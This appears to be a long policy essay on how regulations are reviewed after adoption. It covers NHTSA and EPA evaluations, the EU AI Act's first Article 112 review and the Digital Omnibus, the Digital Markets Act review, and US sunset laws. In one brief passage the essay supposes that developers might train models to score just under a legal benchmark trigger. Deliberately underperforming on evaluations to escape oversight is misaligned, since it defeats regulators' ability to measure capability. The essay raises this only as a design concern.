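Lutter describes both a poor self-review and a good one. In 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to evaluate the Clean Air Act as a whole. The agency estimated that the law's programs had produced about $22 trillion in benefits over 20 years, roughly the net worth of all American households, at a cost of $523 billion. To get this figure, the EPA compared actual pollution with pollution in a hypothetical United States without the programs, where six metropolitan areas would have had dirtier air than Bombay. It also credited the programs with every improvement in air quality, including those caused by factory closures in the early 1980s recession. Lutter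 had criticised the study before, but these faults are specific and all make the agency's work look better.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is a good example of an agency that reviews its own rules. It had completed 92 evaluations of its rules and programs since 1973. In 2008 the transport department also scheduled each existing NHTSA rule for review in a specific year within the following decade. The agency published unwelcome results, such as its finding that the extra brake light prevented far less harm than the agency had forecast.

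That evaluation used older cars as a control group. NHTSA calculated the ratio of rear impacts to other impacts for cars built from 1986 to 1989, which all had the light. It then compared this with the ratio for cars built from 1982 to 1985, most of which didn't, and adjusted for the cars' age. The ratio removes the effect of anything that changes all kinds of crash equally, such as people driving less. The light's benefits were still much larger than its costs.

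NHTSA's contractors measure costs by taking cars apart, weighing the components that a rule requires and estimating what each one costs to make. The agency therefore doesn't have to ask manufacturers, who might exaggerate, or get White House approval for a survey.

Lutter attributes most of the difference between NHTSA and the EPA to data and law. NHTSA can compare cars with and without a safety feature on the same roads, but the EPA has no second atmosphere to use as a comparison. NHTSA must also consider whether a standard is reasonable and practicable under its statute, so evidence about costs can influence its decisions. The law cannot be the whole explanation, because the EPA may weigh costs when it regulates pesticides and still does not routinely evaluate those rules afterwards. Incentives to do so were weak at both agencies, because political leaders reward analysts for work that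 supports new policies, and studies of old rules seldom do. With only two agencies to compare, these explanations are hard to separate.

The list of evaluations that Lutter cites comes from an evaluation division in NHTSA's statistics centre. This suggests that the evaluators did not write the rules, which would fit Aldy's advice to separate rule-writing from evaluation. Lutter does not examine whether the separation made a difference.

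AI regulators could borrow part of NHTSA's method. A developer can run the same model with and without a required safeguard. Comparing an old model with a new one would reveal little about that safeguard, because successive AI models differ in far more ways than successive model years of a car. Switching a filter on and off would show how many harmful answers it blocks and how many reasonable medical questions it refuses, but not whether the rule had discouraged anyone from starting a company.

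NHTSA's program is good evidence that an agency can evaluate its own rules honestly, but even this program is not good evidence that an agency will then change them. Analysts at NHTSA and OMB told Lutter that it was difficult to identify any effect of the evaluations on later policy, because NHTSA also relies on crash tests and engineering studies.

The other reviewers in the table also have weaknesses. OMB can look across all agencies, but its 2011 report to Congress drew conclusions about costs and benefits from studies that often had not measured benefits. Studies of pesticide bans, for example, estimated the cost per acre left untreated but not the effects on health. Lutter found only five rules in the studies with usable estimates of both costs and benefits, all of them from NHTSA.

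A legislative office could be more independent. *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre sceptical of regulation, proposes a nonpartisan office of Congress to conduct and check retrospective analyses. It also suggests evaluating whole programs, because there are too many individual rules to review each one. The office could report directly to the legislators who can amend a statute, though those who voted for it may not welcome unfavourable findings either.

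Outside researchers sometimes find slow side effects that official reviews miss. Lutter describes a study by the economist Michael Greenstone, which compared American counties that met the air-quality limits with counties that did not and so faced stricter regulation. From 1972 to 1987, the counties under stricter regulation lost about $75 billion of output in polluting industries relative to the others, though some of this production may have moved to the cleaner counties. The study did not isolate the effect of any one revision of a limit, so the EPA could not use it to decide which revision to reconsider. Researchers also choose their own subjects, as they did for most of Morgenstern's case studies, so nobody can rely on them to study a given AI rule in a given year.

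### Who can change the rule

A finding matters only if someone has both the power and the duty to act on it. The EPA could not have used Greenstone's result to relax an air-quality limit, because the law forbids it to consider costs when setting one. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the agency must review its drinking-water standards every six years, but any revision has to maintain or increase the protection of health. Legislators may have good reasons to rule out weaker protection, but Lutter points out that this also discourages the agency from looking for standards that are stricter than they need to be.

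An agency can also have the power to act and fail to use it. After lowering the fine-particle limit in 2024, the EPA had until 7 February 2026 to decide which parts of the country met it. Air Quality News' *States sue US EPA over missed air pollution deadline* reports that ten states sued when the EPA missed that date. An AI law could set a fixed date by which the responsible agency must either adopt a reviewer's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. This would not guarantee a change, but it would make a report harder to ignore, and a court could check whether the agency had replied.

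New legislation is the most powerful route because it can change anything in a law, including its basic structure. It also has the clearest democratic authority. But a majority has to agree, and legislators may be busy with something else when a review reaches them. Opening a law to fix one fault also lets interest groups ask for other changes. Some faults can only be fixed this way, as when the AI Act's drafters had to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

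An agency can change a rule without a new vote in the legislature, and the people who write the rule usually know the subject. But a new government can reverse the agency's decision. The EPA kept its limit on fine particles in 2020, tightened it in 2024 under another president, and later, under a third administration, asked a court to strike down the tighter limit. A company planning a factory would have had to prepare for two different limits within six years. AI developers could face similar swings if an agency had wide freedom to rewrite their duties.

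A legislature can give an agency a narrower power to change only technical annexes. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act. This power suits figures that go out of date quickly, and it leaves the main duties unchanged. The objection is that technical changes can have political consequences. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would release some developers from the Act's strictest duties unless the Commission applied those duties to their models on other grounds. Legislators can limit this risk by stating what evidence justifies a change and keeping the right to block it.

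Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators pass branching laws now, most of which would lie dormant until a stated condition came true and then take effect without a further decision. If jobs disappeared, for example, extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich would start, while job growth would trigger other policies. The laws could also restrict training data about human psychological weaknesses more tightly as models became more capable, or ban all such data once a model reached a set benchmark.

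Several AI companies have made similar voluntary promises to add a safeguard if a model gains a dangerous ability. Skladany considers these insufficient because they do not cover every developer and carry no penalties. A law would fix both problems. Companies would also know the consequences in advance, which partly answers the worry about legal certainty.

Legislators have to choose a contingent law's conditions without knowing the future. If the Commission had written its 2021 proposal for the AI Act as a contingent law, it would probably have left out a branch for general-purpose models, because its scheme had no place for them. Skladany replies that legislators could amend a contingent law, but that would return them to the slow process the law was supposed to avoid.

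The choice of measurement also causes problems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A law with a trigger at 90 percent would have to specify which result counted, and developers might then train their models to score below 90 percent. Skladany's employment trigger has a different weakness, because job losses from any cause would set it off. That is harmless if the response is to help the unemployed, who need support in any recession, but job losses unrelated to AI would be a poor reason to restrict it.

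Automatic changes are therefore safest when a mistake is easy to reverse. A false alarm would do little harm if it only started an immediate review or required monthly reports for a limited time. An automatic ban is harder to justify, because one bad measurement could halt useful work. It makes most sense where the danger could become catastrophic before legislators had time to meet, and where they have decided in advance to accept some false alarms.

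## What the first review of the EU AI Act did

The European Commission published the first review of the EU AI Act in May 2026, more than nine months late. The Commission identified one likely gap in the law, which legislators were already closing through a separate amendment, and postponed almost every other question until regulators had more experience with the rules.

### What Article 112 requires

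The Commission must assess two lists every year. Article 5 lists banned practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing. Wider reviews start in August 2028. The first two columns of the table follow *Article 112 Evaluation and Review*, and the last shows who could act on the findings.

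| Review due | Subject | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Banned practices | Parliament and the Council |
| Every year | High-risk uses in Annex III | The Commission, by delegated act |
| August 2028, then every four years | New or wider areas in Annex III, transparency duties, supervision | Parliament and the Council |
| August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether enforcement needs an EU agency | Mostly Parliament and the Council |
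| August 2031 | Enforcement | Parliament and the Council |

The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To remove one, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. Under the rules in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

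This power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, which is the opposite of a sunset clause. The yearly reviews end when the power does. After any review the Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", but it has no deadline for deciding and does not have to explain why it proposed nothing.

The yearly reviews do not have to cover the duties on the most capable general-purpose models. These duties will probably go out of date faster than any other part of the Act, but they have one of the longest waits for a full evaluation. The first report that must evaluate them is due in August 2029, three years after the Commission gained the power to enforce them. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold before then.

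### The evidence behind the first report

The European Commission's first report, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the deadline was August 2025.

The Commission used different tests for the list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses. It would consider a new ban necessary only if a practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights, the existing bans did not cover it, and other EU laws left a gap. For the high-risk list, it applied the Act's own test, which compares a use with those already listed. Novelty or public concern would not be enough without "a demonstrable and comparable risk".

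It then gathered evidence from three sources. The first was the member states, which it consulted at four meetings in May and June 2025. Most governments present saw no need for new bans, and many took the same view of the high-risk list. Nine confirmed their view on the bans in writing, and seven did so for the high-risk uses.

A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses. Organisations sent 409 of them, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society groups. Just over 10 percent of respondents proposed extra bans, and about 20 percent wanted to add or extend high-risk uses. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists of banned and high-risk uses, much as the American Small Business Administration treated silence in its section 610 reviews. But the consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so some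 respondents may have had no view on whether to change the lists, and the figures cannot show how many were satisfied.

The third source was an OECD database of AI incidents, which uses AI to collect cases from public sources, mainly news reports. It contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Commission officials judged that almost half fell outside the Act or were covered by other EU laws, such as copyright law. About 10 percent involved AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some of the rest involved unlabelled deepfakes or had not yet harmed anyone. About 1,140 incidents, or 30 percent of the total, needed closer study, and two thirds of these were potentially relevant to the bans.

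The Commission acknowledged that the database was incomplete, that many cases happened outside Europe and that the summaries were often too short to classify, so it mostly gave rough quantities such as "a substantial portion" instead of counts. Later reviewers will therefore find it hard to tell whether any type of incident has become more common.

The first report was mainly a search for harmful systems missing from the Act's lists, which was all that Article 112 required of the yearly review. News reports are a reasonable source for that search, but they provide little evidence of the Act's effects, which a retrospective review would assess. The Commission did not examine whether the bans had discouraged useful products, or whether preparing for the high-risk duties had driven small developers out of the market.

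### One gap and a list for monitoring

The search found a considerable number of incidents involving practices that Article 5 did not clearly ban, including AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The Commission concluded that the bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities could not apply to these systems, because the systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything harmful. It called this a "potential regulatory gap" that needed further analysis, and proposed no amendment.

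The Commission marked other systems for monitoring. The table gives the main ones.

| AI systems | Change considered | Main reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy and companion chatbots | Ban or high-risk | Existing rules may cover the worst cases |
| Emotion recognition in migration | Ban | No evidence that high-risk duties would be too weak |
| Addictive or manipulative design | Ban | Existing bans and consumer law may cover it |
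| Scams and financial fraud | Ban | Existing bans may apply if the loss is significant |
| Writing malware | Ban | Other EU laws seem to cover it |
| Political disinformation | High-risk | Other laws cover part of it, and guidelines may clarify the rest |
| Welfare, tenant screening and more types of insurance | High-risk | Guidelines were due, and data on actual harm were lacking |
| Debt collection | High-risk | Too little data on use and harm |
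| More of the systems that run critical infrastructure | High-risk | Too little data on use and harm |
| Permits for driving, firearms or explosives | High-risk | Little evidence of high risk |

### Whether it was too early to judge

The Commission was cautious mainly because it lacked experience with the Act. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and nobody could enforce the bans until August 2026. Member states had made the same argument in 2025.

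It is a good reason not to judge how well the rules work. Nobody can measure whether the high-risk duties protect job applicants until the makers of hiring software have to follow them. Waiting also makes sense when a ban's scope depends on interpretation. For example, a fraudster who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice may already be breaking the ban on deceptive AI, depending on how large a loss counts as significant. Regulators' decisions will help settle that.

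Lack of experience is a weaker reason for leaving a system off a list. The Commission found the gap on sexual images without enforcement experience, by comparing incidents with the wording of Article 5. It had also concluded that most therapy chatbots fitted none of the uses in Annex III. Regulators will learn little about those chatbots from years of enforcing duties on hiring software. To decide whether to add them, the Commission needs evidence of how often they harm their users, and researchers can collect that before any high-risk duty starts. The evidence may still have been too limited in 2026 to justify adding them, but waiting for the high-risk duties will do little to improve it.

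The Commission saw no immediate need to ban emotion recognition in migration because there was no evidence that the high-risk duties would fail to protect people's rights, but such evidence cannot exist until those duties apply.

Some of the reasoning also seems to predate the report. The Commission wrote that it could evaluate the bans more fully only once they had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge. By 20 May 2026 the bans had applied for more than 15 months. The consultation had closed ten months earlier, and the incident data ended almost a year before publication. The Commission missed its deadline but did not use the extra time to update either source.

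### How the Digital Omnibus changed the Act

While the Commission was finishing its review, Parliament and the Council were negotiating amendments to the Act. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, partly to delay the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. Parliament approved an amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

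The final text added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the bans if it sells a system intended to make such material. It also breaks them if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without much technical effort. A person or business using a system breaks the bans only by using it to make such material.

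The review found the same gap, but there is little sign that it led to the bans. Bertuzzi reported on 11 March 2026 that the Commission had told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. By then, lawmakers and governments were pushing to add explicit bans to the Omnibus. The Commission published its review ten weeks later, in the same month that legislators reached a deal.

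In the preamble to the Omnibus, EU legislators cited the duty to keep Article 5 under review but not the review's findings. They gave no figures for the spread of "nudification" apps or the harm to victims. Commission staff may have shared their legal analysis with the negotiators, and the letter to Lagodinsky shows that the conclusion of that analysis was available by March. Even so, the review probably did no more than support a change that others had already started.

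The review might have had more influence if it had been on time. The Commission had its incident data and consultation responses by July 2025. If it had published the report that August, three months before the Omnibus proposal, it could have put the bans in that proposal itself. The bans would not necessarily have come into force sooner, because the rest of the negotiation would still have had to finish.

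The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses (to 2 December 2027) and by a year for AI in regulated products (to 2 August 2028).

Nobody yet had to follow the duties, so the evidence for this delay concerned preparation for them. The standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would endanger the start of the duties and could raise costs significantly. The missing standards were stronger evidence than the unspecified data legislators cited for loosening the duty on staff training, because it is easy to verify that a standard does not exist. But the preamble contains no estimate of how much the delay would save companies, or of how much harm high-risk systems might do in the meantime. The yearly review could not have supplied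 either estimate, because Article 112 limits it to the contents of the two lists.

### What the delay does to later reviews

The Omnibus makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, and none of them amends Article 112. Legislators moved the start of the high-risk duties but left the review dates unchanged. The table shows how many months the duties will have applied when each wider report is due.

| Report due | Annex III uses, original plan | Annex III uses, now | Regulated products, original plan | Regulated products, now |
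|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 August 2029 | 36 | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 August 2031 | 60 | 44 | 48 | 36 |

The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products will start on the day the 2028 reports are due. The yearly reviews due in 2026 and 2027 also fall before any high-risk duties apply, so the Commission can give the same reason for caution in both.

Even the eight months for Annex III uses are optimistic, because the first review appeared ten months after its consultation closed. With the same gap, evidence gathering for a report in August 2028 would end in October 2027, two months before the first high-risk duties begin.

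The duties will also reach few systems at first. If a high-risk system is on the market before the starting date, it stays exempt until the company significantly changes its design, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Some companies may therefore hurry to launch products before December 2027. Reviewers could check for this by counting launches in the months before and after the deadline, but only if somebody records the launch dates.

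Other amendments will affect the data available to reviewers. The original Act required the Commission to set a standard template for companies' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The Omnibus replaces that template with guidance and a voluntary template, which gives companies more flexibility but will make their results harder to compare. It also shortens the entries that companies must make in an EU database when they decide that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk. But the AI Office can now order some companies to give it access to their systems and to keep records. The Office received these powers for enforcement, but the records could also help reviewers.

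In the 2028 reports, the Commission must pay attention to how many companies have entered the market since the Act began to apply, and how many of them are small or medium-sized. These figures could show whether the Act has gradually affected market entry, but they will mean little without a baseline from before it applied. The Commission could still collect that baseline from company registers, most of which go back well before the Act.

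It would be better for the 2028 reports to cover only what can be assessed without experience of Annex III uses, such as whether national authorities have enough staff and whether the standards exist. The general report of August 2029 could then cover the effects of the high-risk duties. Legislators could instead postpone the 2028 reports by 16 months to restore the two years of experience with Annex III uses that they originally planned, but this would also delay the parts that don't need it.

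### The Digital Markets Act after two years

Another EU review suggests that even two years may not be enough. The Digital Markets Act places duties on the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers, to make digital markets fairer and more open to competitors. Most of its effects began in March 2024. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission completed its first review in April 2026, just before the 3 May deadline.

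This review had much more evidence to draw on than the one on the AI Act. The Commission received more than 450 contributions and could examine some of the law's results. Smaller web browsers, for example, had gained users since gatekeepers began showing people a choice of browsers. The Commission concluded that the law had helped to make markets fairer and did not need amending.

The Commission also called several proposed changes premature. Many contributors wanted to stop companies such as Apple and Google from pre-installing their own apps or making them the default, but the Commission decided to keep monitoring the issue. Others wanted to require social networks to work with their rivals, as the largest messaging services must. The Commission said it was too soon to draw conclusions because the messaging duty had not yet been widely taken up. A policy officer at the European Consumer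 Organisation argued that the Commission should have extended the duty anyway.

Leaving the law unchanged may have been right, and the Commission was taking other steps. In November 2025 it had opened three investigations into cloud computing, one of which could lead to changes in the law. It was also considering whether some AI services counted as virtual assistants, a category the law already covers. These steps show that a regulator can sometimes respond to a new technology by applying an existing rule.

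The Commission asked for more evidence in both reviews, although one law had applied for two years and most of the other did not yet apply. Two reviews by the same institution are not enough to establish a pattern. But if the Commission applies a similar standard in August 2028, it will almost certainly conclude that eight months is too short a time to judge the high-risk duties.

### Can EU laws respond to what reviewers find?

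Schrepel applied the framework of monitoring, triggers, routes for change and learning institutions to eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024, including the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, and compared the laws on 14 criteria.

The AI Act did well on several of them. Schrepel describes its combination of yearly and four-yearly reviews as arguably unprecedented in EU digital law. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, a law on semiconductors, had developed indicators for assessing their performance. The AI Act also created a board that can recommend amendments, including to the two lists. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) cites Schrepel's work in calling the Act potentially one of the most adaptive EU digital laws. It also points to the Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision.

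The AI Act was weaker on data because it does not require machine-readable reports. It was also weaker on who can start a revision because, as in the other seven laws, only the Commission can. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel concluded that the EU had built "an immune system that detects pathogens but cannot produce antibodies".

Two points behind that conclusion are mistaken. Schrepel wrote that the Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III but not remove them, although the Act allows both. Schrepel also wrote that the Commission "may" propose revisions in response to new technology or risks, while the Act's wording is "shall, if necessary". The second mistake matters less, because the Commission decides whether a revision is necessary.

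The events of 2026 support only part of the claim. The EU did amend the Act in response, but outside the review system. Legislators added the bans while negotiating a proposal the Commission had made for other reasons. The review led to no immediate change in Annex III, the only list the Commission could have amended on its own.

Detection was arguably the review's bigger weakness. The Commission relied on summaries of news stories, treated silence as approval and finished nine months late. Schrepel's longer article is more relevant to this weakness than the immune-system comparison, because it criticises EU digital laws for giving regulators so little information about the markets they regulate.

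The scoring is also limited because it measures what the laws require, not what officials do. The AI Act gets credit for requiring a yearly review, but the first review appeared more than 21 months after the Act entered into force.

Schrepel proposes letting member states with at least 35 percent of the EU's population demand a review. This would probably have made no difference in 2025, when most of the governments the Commission consulted preferred to wait. Machine-readable reports would help more, especially from December 2027, when companies must start reporting serious incidents with Annex III systems. The Commission could then count similar cases from year to year.

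Schrepel also criticises the lack of coordination between changes to the EU's digital laws. The Digital Fitness Check, a Commission review of how those laws work together, could partly fill this gap. The Commission opened it in November 2025, on the day it proposed the Omnibus, and took public comments until March 2026, so its findings could not have shaped that proposal. The check may reveal combined burdens that a review of a single law would miss. But it is part of a programme to simplify EU rules, and American look-backs with a similar aim were better at finding duties to cut than dangers the rules had missed.

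## What happened when legislatures gave laws expiry dates

The European Commission could put off most questions about the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act because both laws stayed in force while it waited. An expiry date removes that option because supporters must win a vote to keep the law.

### How an expiry date reverses the default

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that three bodies, such as two chambers of a legislature and a president, must all agree to any change in the law. Each favours a certain law with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If the law is permanent, it ends only if all three oppose it:

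0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

If the law has an expiry date, it survives only if all three favour it:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

The permanent law has a 97 percent chance of surviving and the expiring law has a 34 percent chance, although both have the same support. The gap arises because the three bodies disagree 63 percent of the time, and when they disagree, the permanent law stays in force and the expiring law lapses.

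Bargaining makes the default less important. The chance that exactly one body objects to renewal is 0.441, and in that case the other two can offer an amendment in return for its agreement. Supporters of repeal can do the same when only one body wants to keep a permanent law. Party ties also matter, because bodies controlled by the same party tend to agree. The table shows how the two probabilities change.

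| Assumption | Permanent law repealed | Expiring law renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent views, no bargaining | 0.027 | 0.343 |
| A lone objector accepts a deal half the time | 0.122 | 0.564 |
| All three follow one party half the time | 0.164 | 0.522 |
| All three always follow one party | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the law survives with probability 0.7 whether or not it has an expiry date. The default matters most when different parties control the three bodies and none will make a deal.

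The example assumes that every legislative body holds a vote. In practice, a chamber may favour renewing a law but run out of time to vote, and the law then expires just as if the chamber had voted against it.

When the first U.S. Congress debated a tax on imports in 1789, some members thought the tax did not need an expiry date because a later Congress could repeal it. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. Gerry's side won, and the tax was given an expiry date (Gersen, 2007, *Temporary Legislation*).

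### The case for temporary laws

Legal scholar Jacob Gersen concludes that either a temporary or a permanent law can take more work in total. Supporters of a permanent law make one large effort to pass it, then smaller efforts to defend it against repeal. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, and opponents have little reason to attack a law that will soon end, but its supporters must win again to renew it. The clearer effect of an expiry date is to move some of the work, and the decision whether to keep the law, to a later legislature.

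The second vote also lets legislators use what they have learned since the first. This helps most when the original decision was likely to be wrong, for example because legislators acted soon after a frightening event and the public overestimated the danger. Gersen therefore recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks. If the first decision was probably right, a second vote mainly adds the risk that a good law will lapse.

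The argument depends on legislators paying attention at renewal, as Alexander Hamilton expected them to. The American Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Hamilton argued in 1787 that each renewal would make Congress debate the army in public and let the opposition raise the alarm. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven, because legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law.

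The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes expiring laws from experimental ones in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). An experimental law also expires, but it applies only to certain places or people, and legislators evaluate the results before deciding whether to extend it to everyone. For example, a government might try a new licensing rule in two regions for three years. The other regions then provide a comparison group, which a national law with an expiry date lacks.

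Experimental laws treat similar people differently, which needs a justification, and a poorly designed experiment may teach legislators nothing. Ranchordás argues that temporary rules are compatible with legal certainty because people can plan around an end date they know in advance. That argument is stronger for a law that ends on schedule than for one that legislators might renew at the last minute.

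### Sunset laws in the American states

The modern sunset movement began in Colorado, where the local branch of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, had struggled to reform the state's regulators. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Such a law schedules many agencies to end on set dates unless the legislature renews them. By 1982, 36 states had some version, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002). In 1978, the United States Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have required Congress to review most federal programs at least every ten years, but the bill never became law.

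*Sunset in Texas* (Sunset Advisory Commission, 2025) describes the state's system, one of the best known. An agency whose expiry date is approaching first evaluates itself. Full-time commission staff then study the agency, take confidential comments from the public and publish recommendations. Ten legislators and two members of the public hold a hearing and vote on what to propose. The legislature considers these proposals in a bill, which it can amend like any other. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to close down.

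The schedule covers 134 bodies, usually on a 12-year cycle, and an average of 22 are reviewed every two years. Reviewers must ask whether the state still needs the agency and whether it could protect the public with fewer burdens. Auditors or legislative staff usually do this work in other states, many of which review only licensing boards.

State legislatures had used sunset laws to close 271 boards and agencies by 1982 and about 325 by January 1989, according to Daniels in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*. These totals overstate how much government shrank. Florida, for example, ended 90 agencies under its sunset law but created 104 new ones. Nationally, legislatures ended about 13 percent of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, a figure that McNeely attributes to the National Conference of State Legislatures in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*

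Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study for the Mercatus Center, collected 505 more recent reviews from 11 states.

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Hawaii, Maryland, Nevada, Oklahoma and Washington | 104 | 11 | 11% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 48 | 0 | 0% |

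Legislatures ended 21 percent of the agencies they reviewed. Ohio raises that share because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, legislatures ended 11 percent and renewed 89 percent. In the three-body example, that renewal rate would require each body to favour renewal with probability 0.96. Legislators either support nearly every agency or find a compromise with those who don't.

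Legislators often compromise by changing the agency. Baugus and Bose looked at a small, unscientific sample of 15 reviews. Seven led to renewal with significant changes, five to renewal without them, two to abolition and one to a deferred decision. Maryland, for example, ended its separate board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and moved their regulation to a committee of the nursing board.

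### Why many states stopped and Texas didn't

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. A study that McMurtry quotes gave several reasons, including the cost of reviews, heavy lobbying, little public interest and disappointment that so few agencies were abolished. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina's legislature dropped its program in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than the state gained from them.

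Weak legislatures often had the most to gain from sunset reviews but had particular trouble keeping them going. Daniels found that states that were usually slow to adopt new policies were among the first to pass sunset laws, and suggests that their legislatures wanted help in supervising the executive. But a part-time legislature with few staff struggles to carry out thorough reviews. Apart from Illinois, the states that dropped sunset review by 1990 mostly had weak legislatures.

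Texas nearly joined them in 1993. According to McNeely, Governor Ann Richards and the leaders of both chambers wanted to abolish the process, which Richards called "the lobbyists' full-employment act". Her appointees were trying to reform the state's insurance regulator and complained that preparing for its review took up much of their staff's time. Lobbyists were using the review to undo some of the reforms.

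Texas Monthly defended sunset review, arguing that ordinary bills can die quietly in committee, while a bill to renew an agency has to reach a vote. For example, Texas nursing homes could let untrained employees apply pesticides, and a bill to end this exemption would have stood little chance against their lobbyists. But when the agency that regulated pest control came up for review in 1991, the commission found no justification for the exemption, and the legislature removed it.

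Supporters in the legislature helped the process survive. The magazine attributes the process's effectiveness to its full-time, independent staff, which fits a 1992 survey of states by the National Conference of State Legislatures. In that survey, states satisfied with their sunset laws tended to provide enough staff, move their attention from licensing boards to major agencies, and treat abolition as a less important goal.

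Texas also claims large savings, but the claimed return has fallen. The state's Sunset Advisory Commission estimated a return of $42.50 for every dollar it spent between 1982 and 2001. A Nevada study put the return at $27 over the 27 years to 2009, and the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* now gives $17 since 1985. The methods may differ, and estimates made when a bill passes do not show what the state later saved. But one would expect a decline if the first reviews removed the most obvious waste. Baugus and Bose suggest that this could also explain why some states lost interest.

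Comparisons between states are less favorable to sunset laws. Baugus and Bose describe a doctoral study by Jonathan Waller, which found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference could easily have been chance. A later study, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of state regulation more than other kinds of review did. That is weak evidence that the remaining rules were better, because losing a useful safety rule would count as a success.

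### Leverage over the executive

Baugus and Bose concluded that sunset laws mainly help a legislature control agencies that the governor runs, though they had expected to find that legislators used the threat of expiry to collect donations and favours. A legislature creates an agency for its own purposes, but the agency's managers answer to the governor and gradually adopt the governor's priorities. Legislators could cut the agency's budget, but the agency is often part of a large department that they don't want to harm. An expiry date lets them threaten the agency alone, so its managers have reason to take their wishes seriously.

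On this reading, sunset laws can have a strong effect even if abolition is rare, as long as legislators occasionally carry out the threat. Baugus and Bose cite the Texas board that licensed dentists, which expired after it failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted and was later re-created. The theory also fits Daniels's finding that weak legislatures adopted sunset laws early. In most states, part-time legislators face a full-time governor.

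Results from Texas in 2024 and 2025 raise doubt about how much the threat of abolition matters. The legislature could not abolish nine of the 12 bodies under review, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* reports that it still enacted about three quarters of the proposed changes to laws and funding. The overall rate since 2001 has been 80 percent. Well-researched proposals from a commission of senior legislators may succeed without a threat of abolition, at least for uncontroversial agencies. One cycle is too little to settle this, but it suggests that some of the Texas system's success is due to its staff rather than its expiry dates.

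The most ambitious statistical study suggests the opposite. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, it used difference-in-differences on state data for 1963 to 2022 to estimate the effects of different kinds of sunset law. Quandt, a co-author of the study and the institute's chief economist, concludes that laws that end agencies brought the most consistent gains, though results varied widely between states, and that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible. The institute is an advocacy group. States chose when to adopt these laws, often as part of wider reforms, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the expiry date.

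### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which is close to Gersen's model of a temporary response to a frightening new risk. After an intense debate and some brief extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006, added some safeguards and ordered audits of how investigators used certain powers.

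The other two powers kept an expiry date, as did a third from a 2004 law. One of the three let investigators obtain business records. Congress extended all three powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing them. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business-records power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no terrorist threat in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

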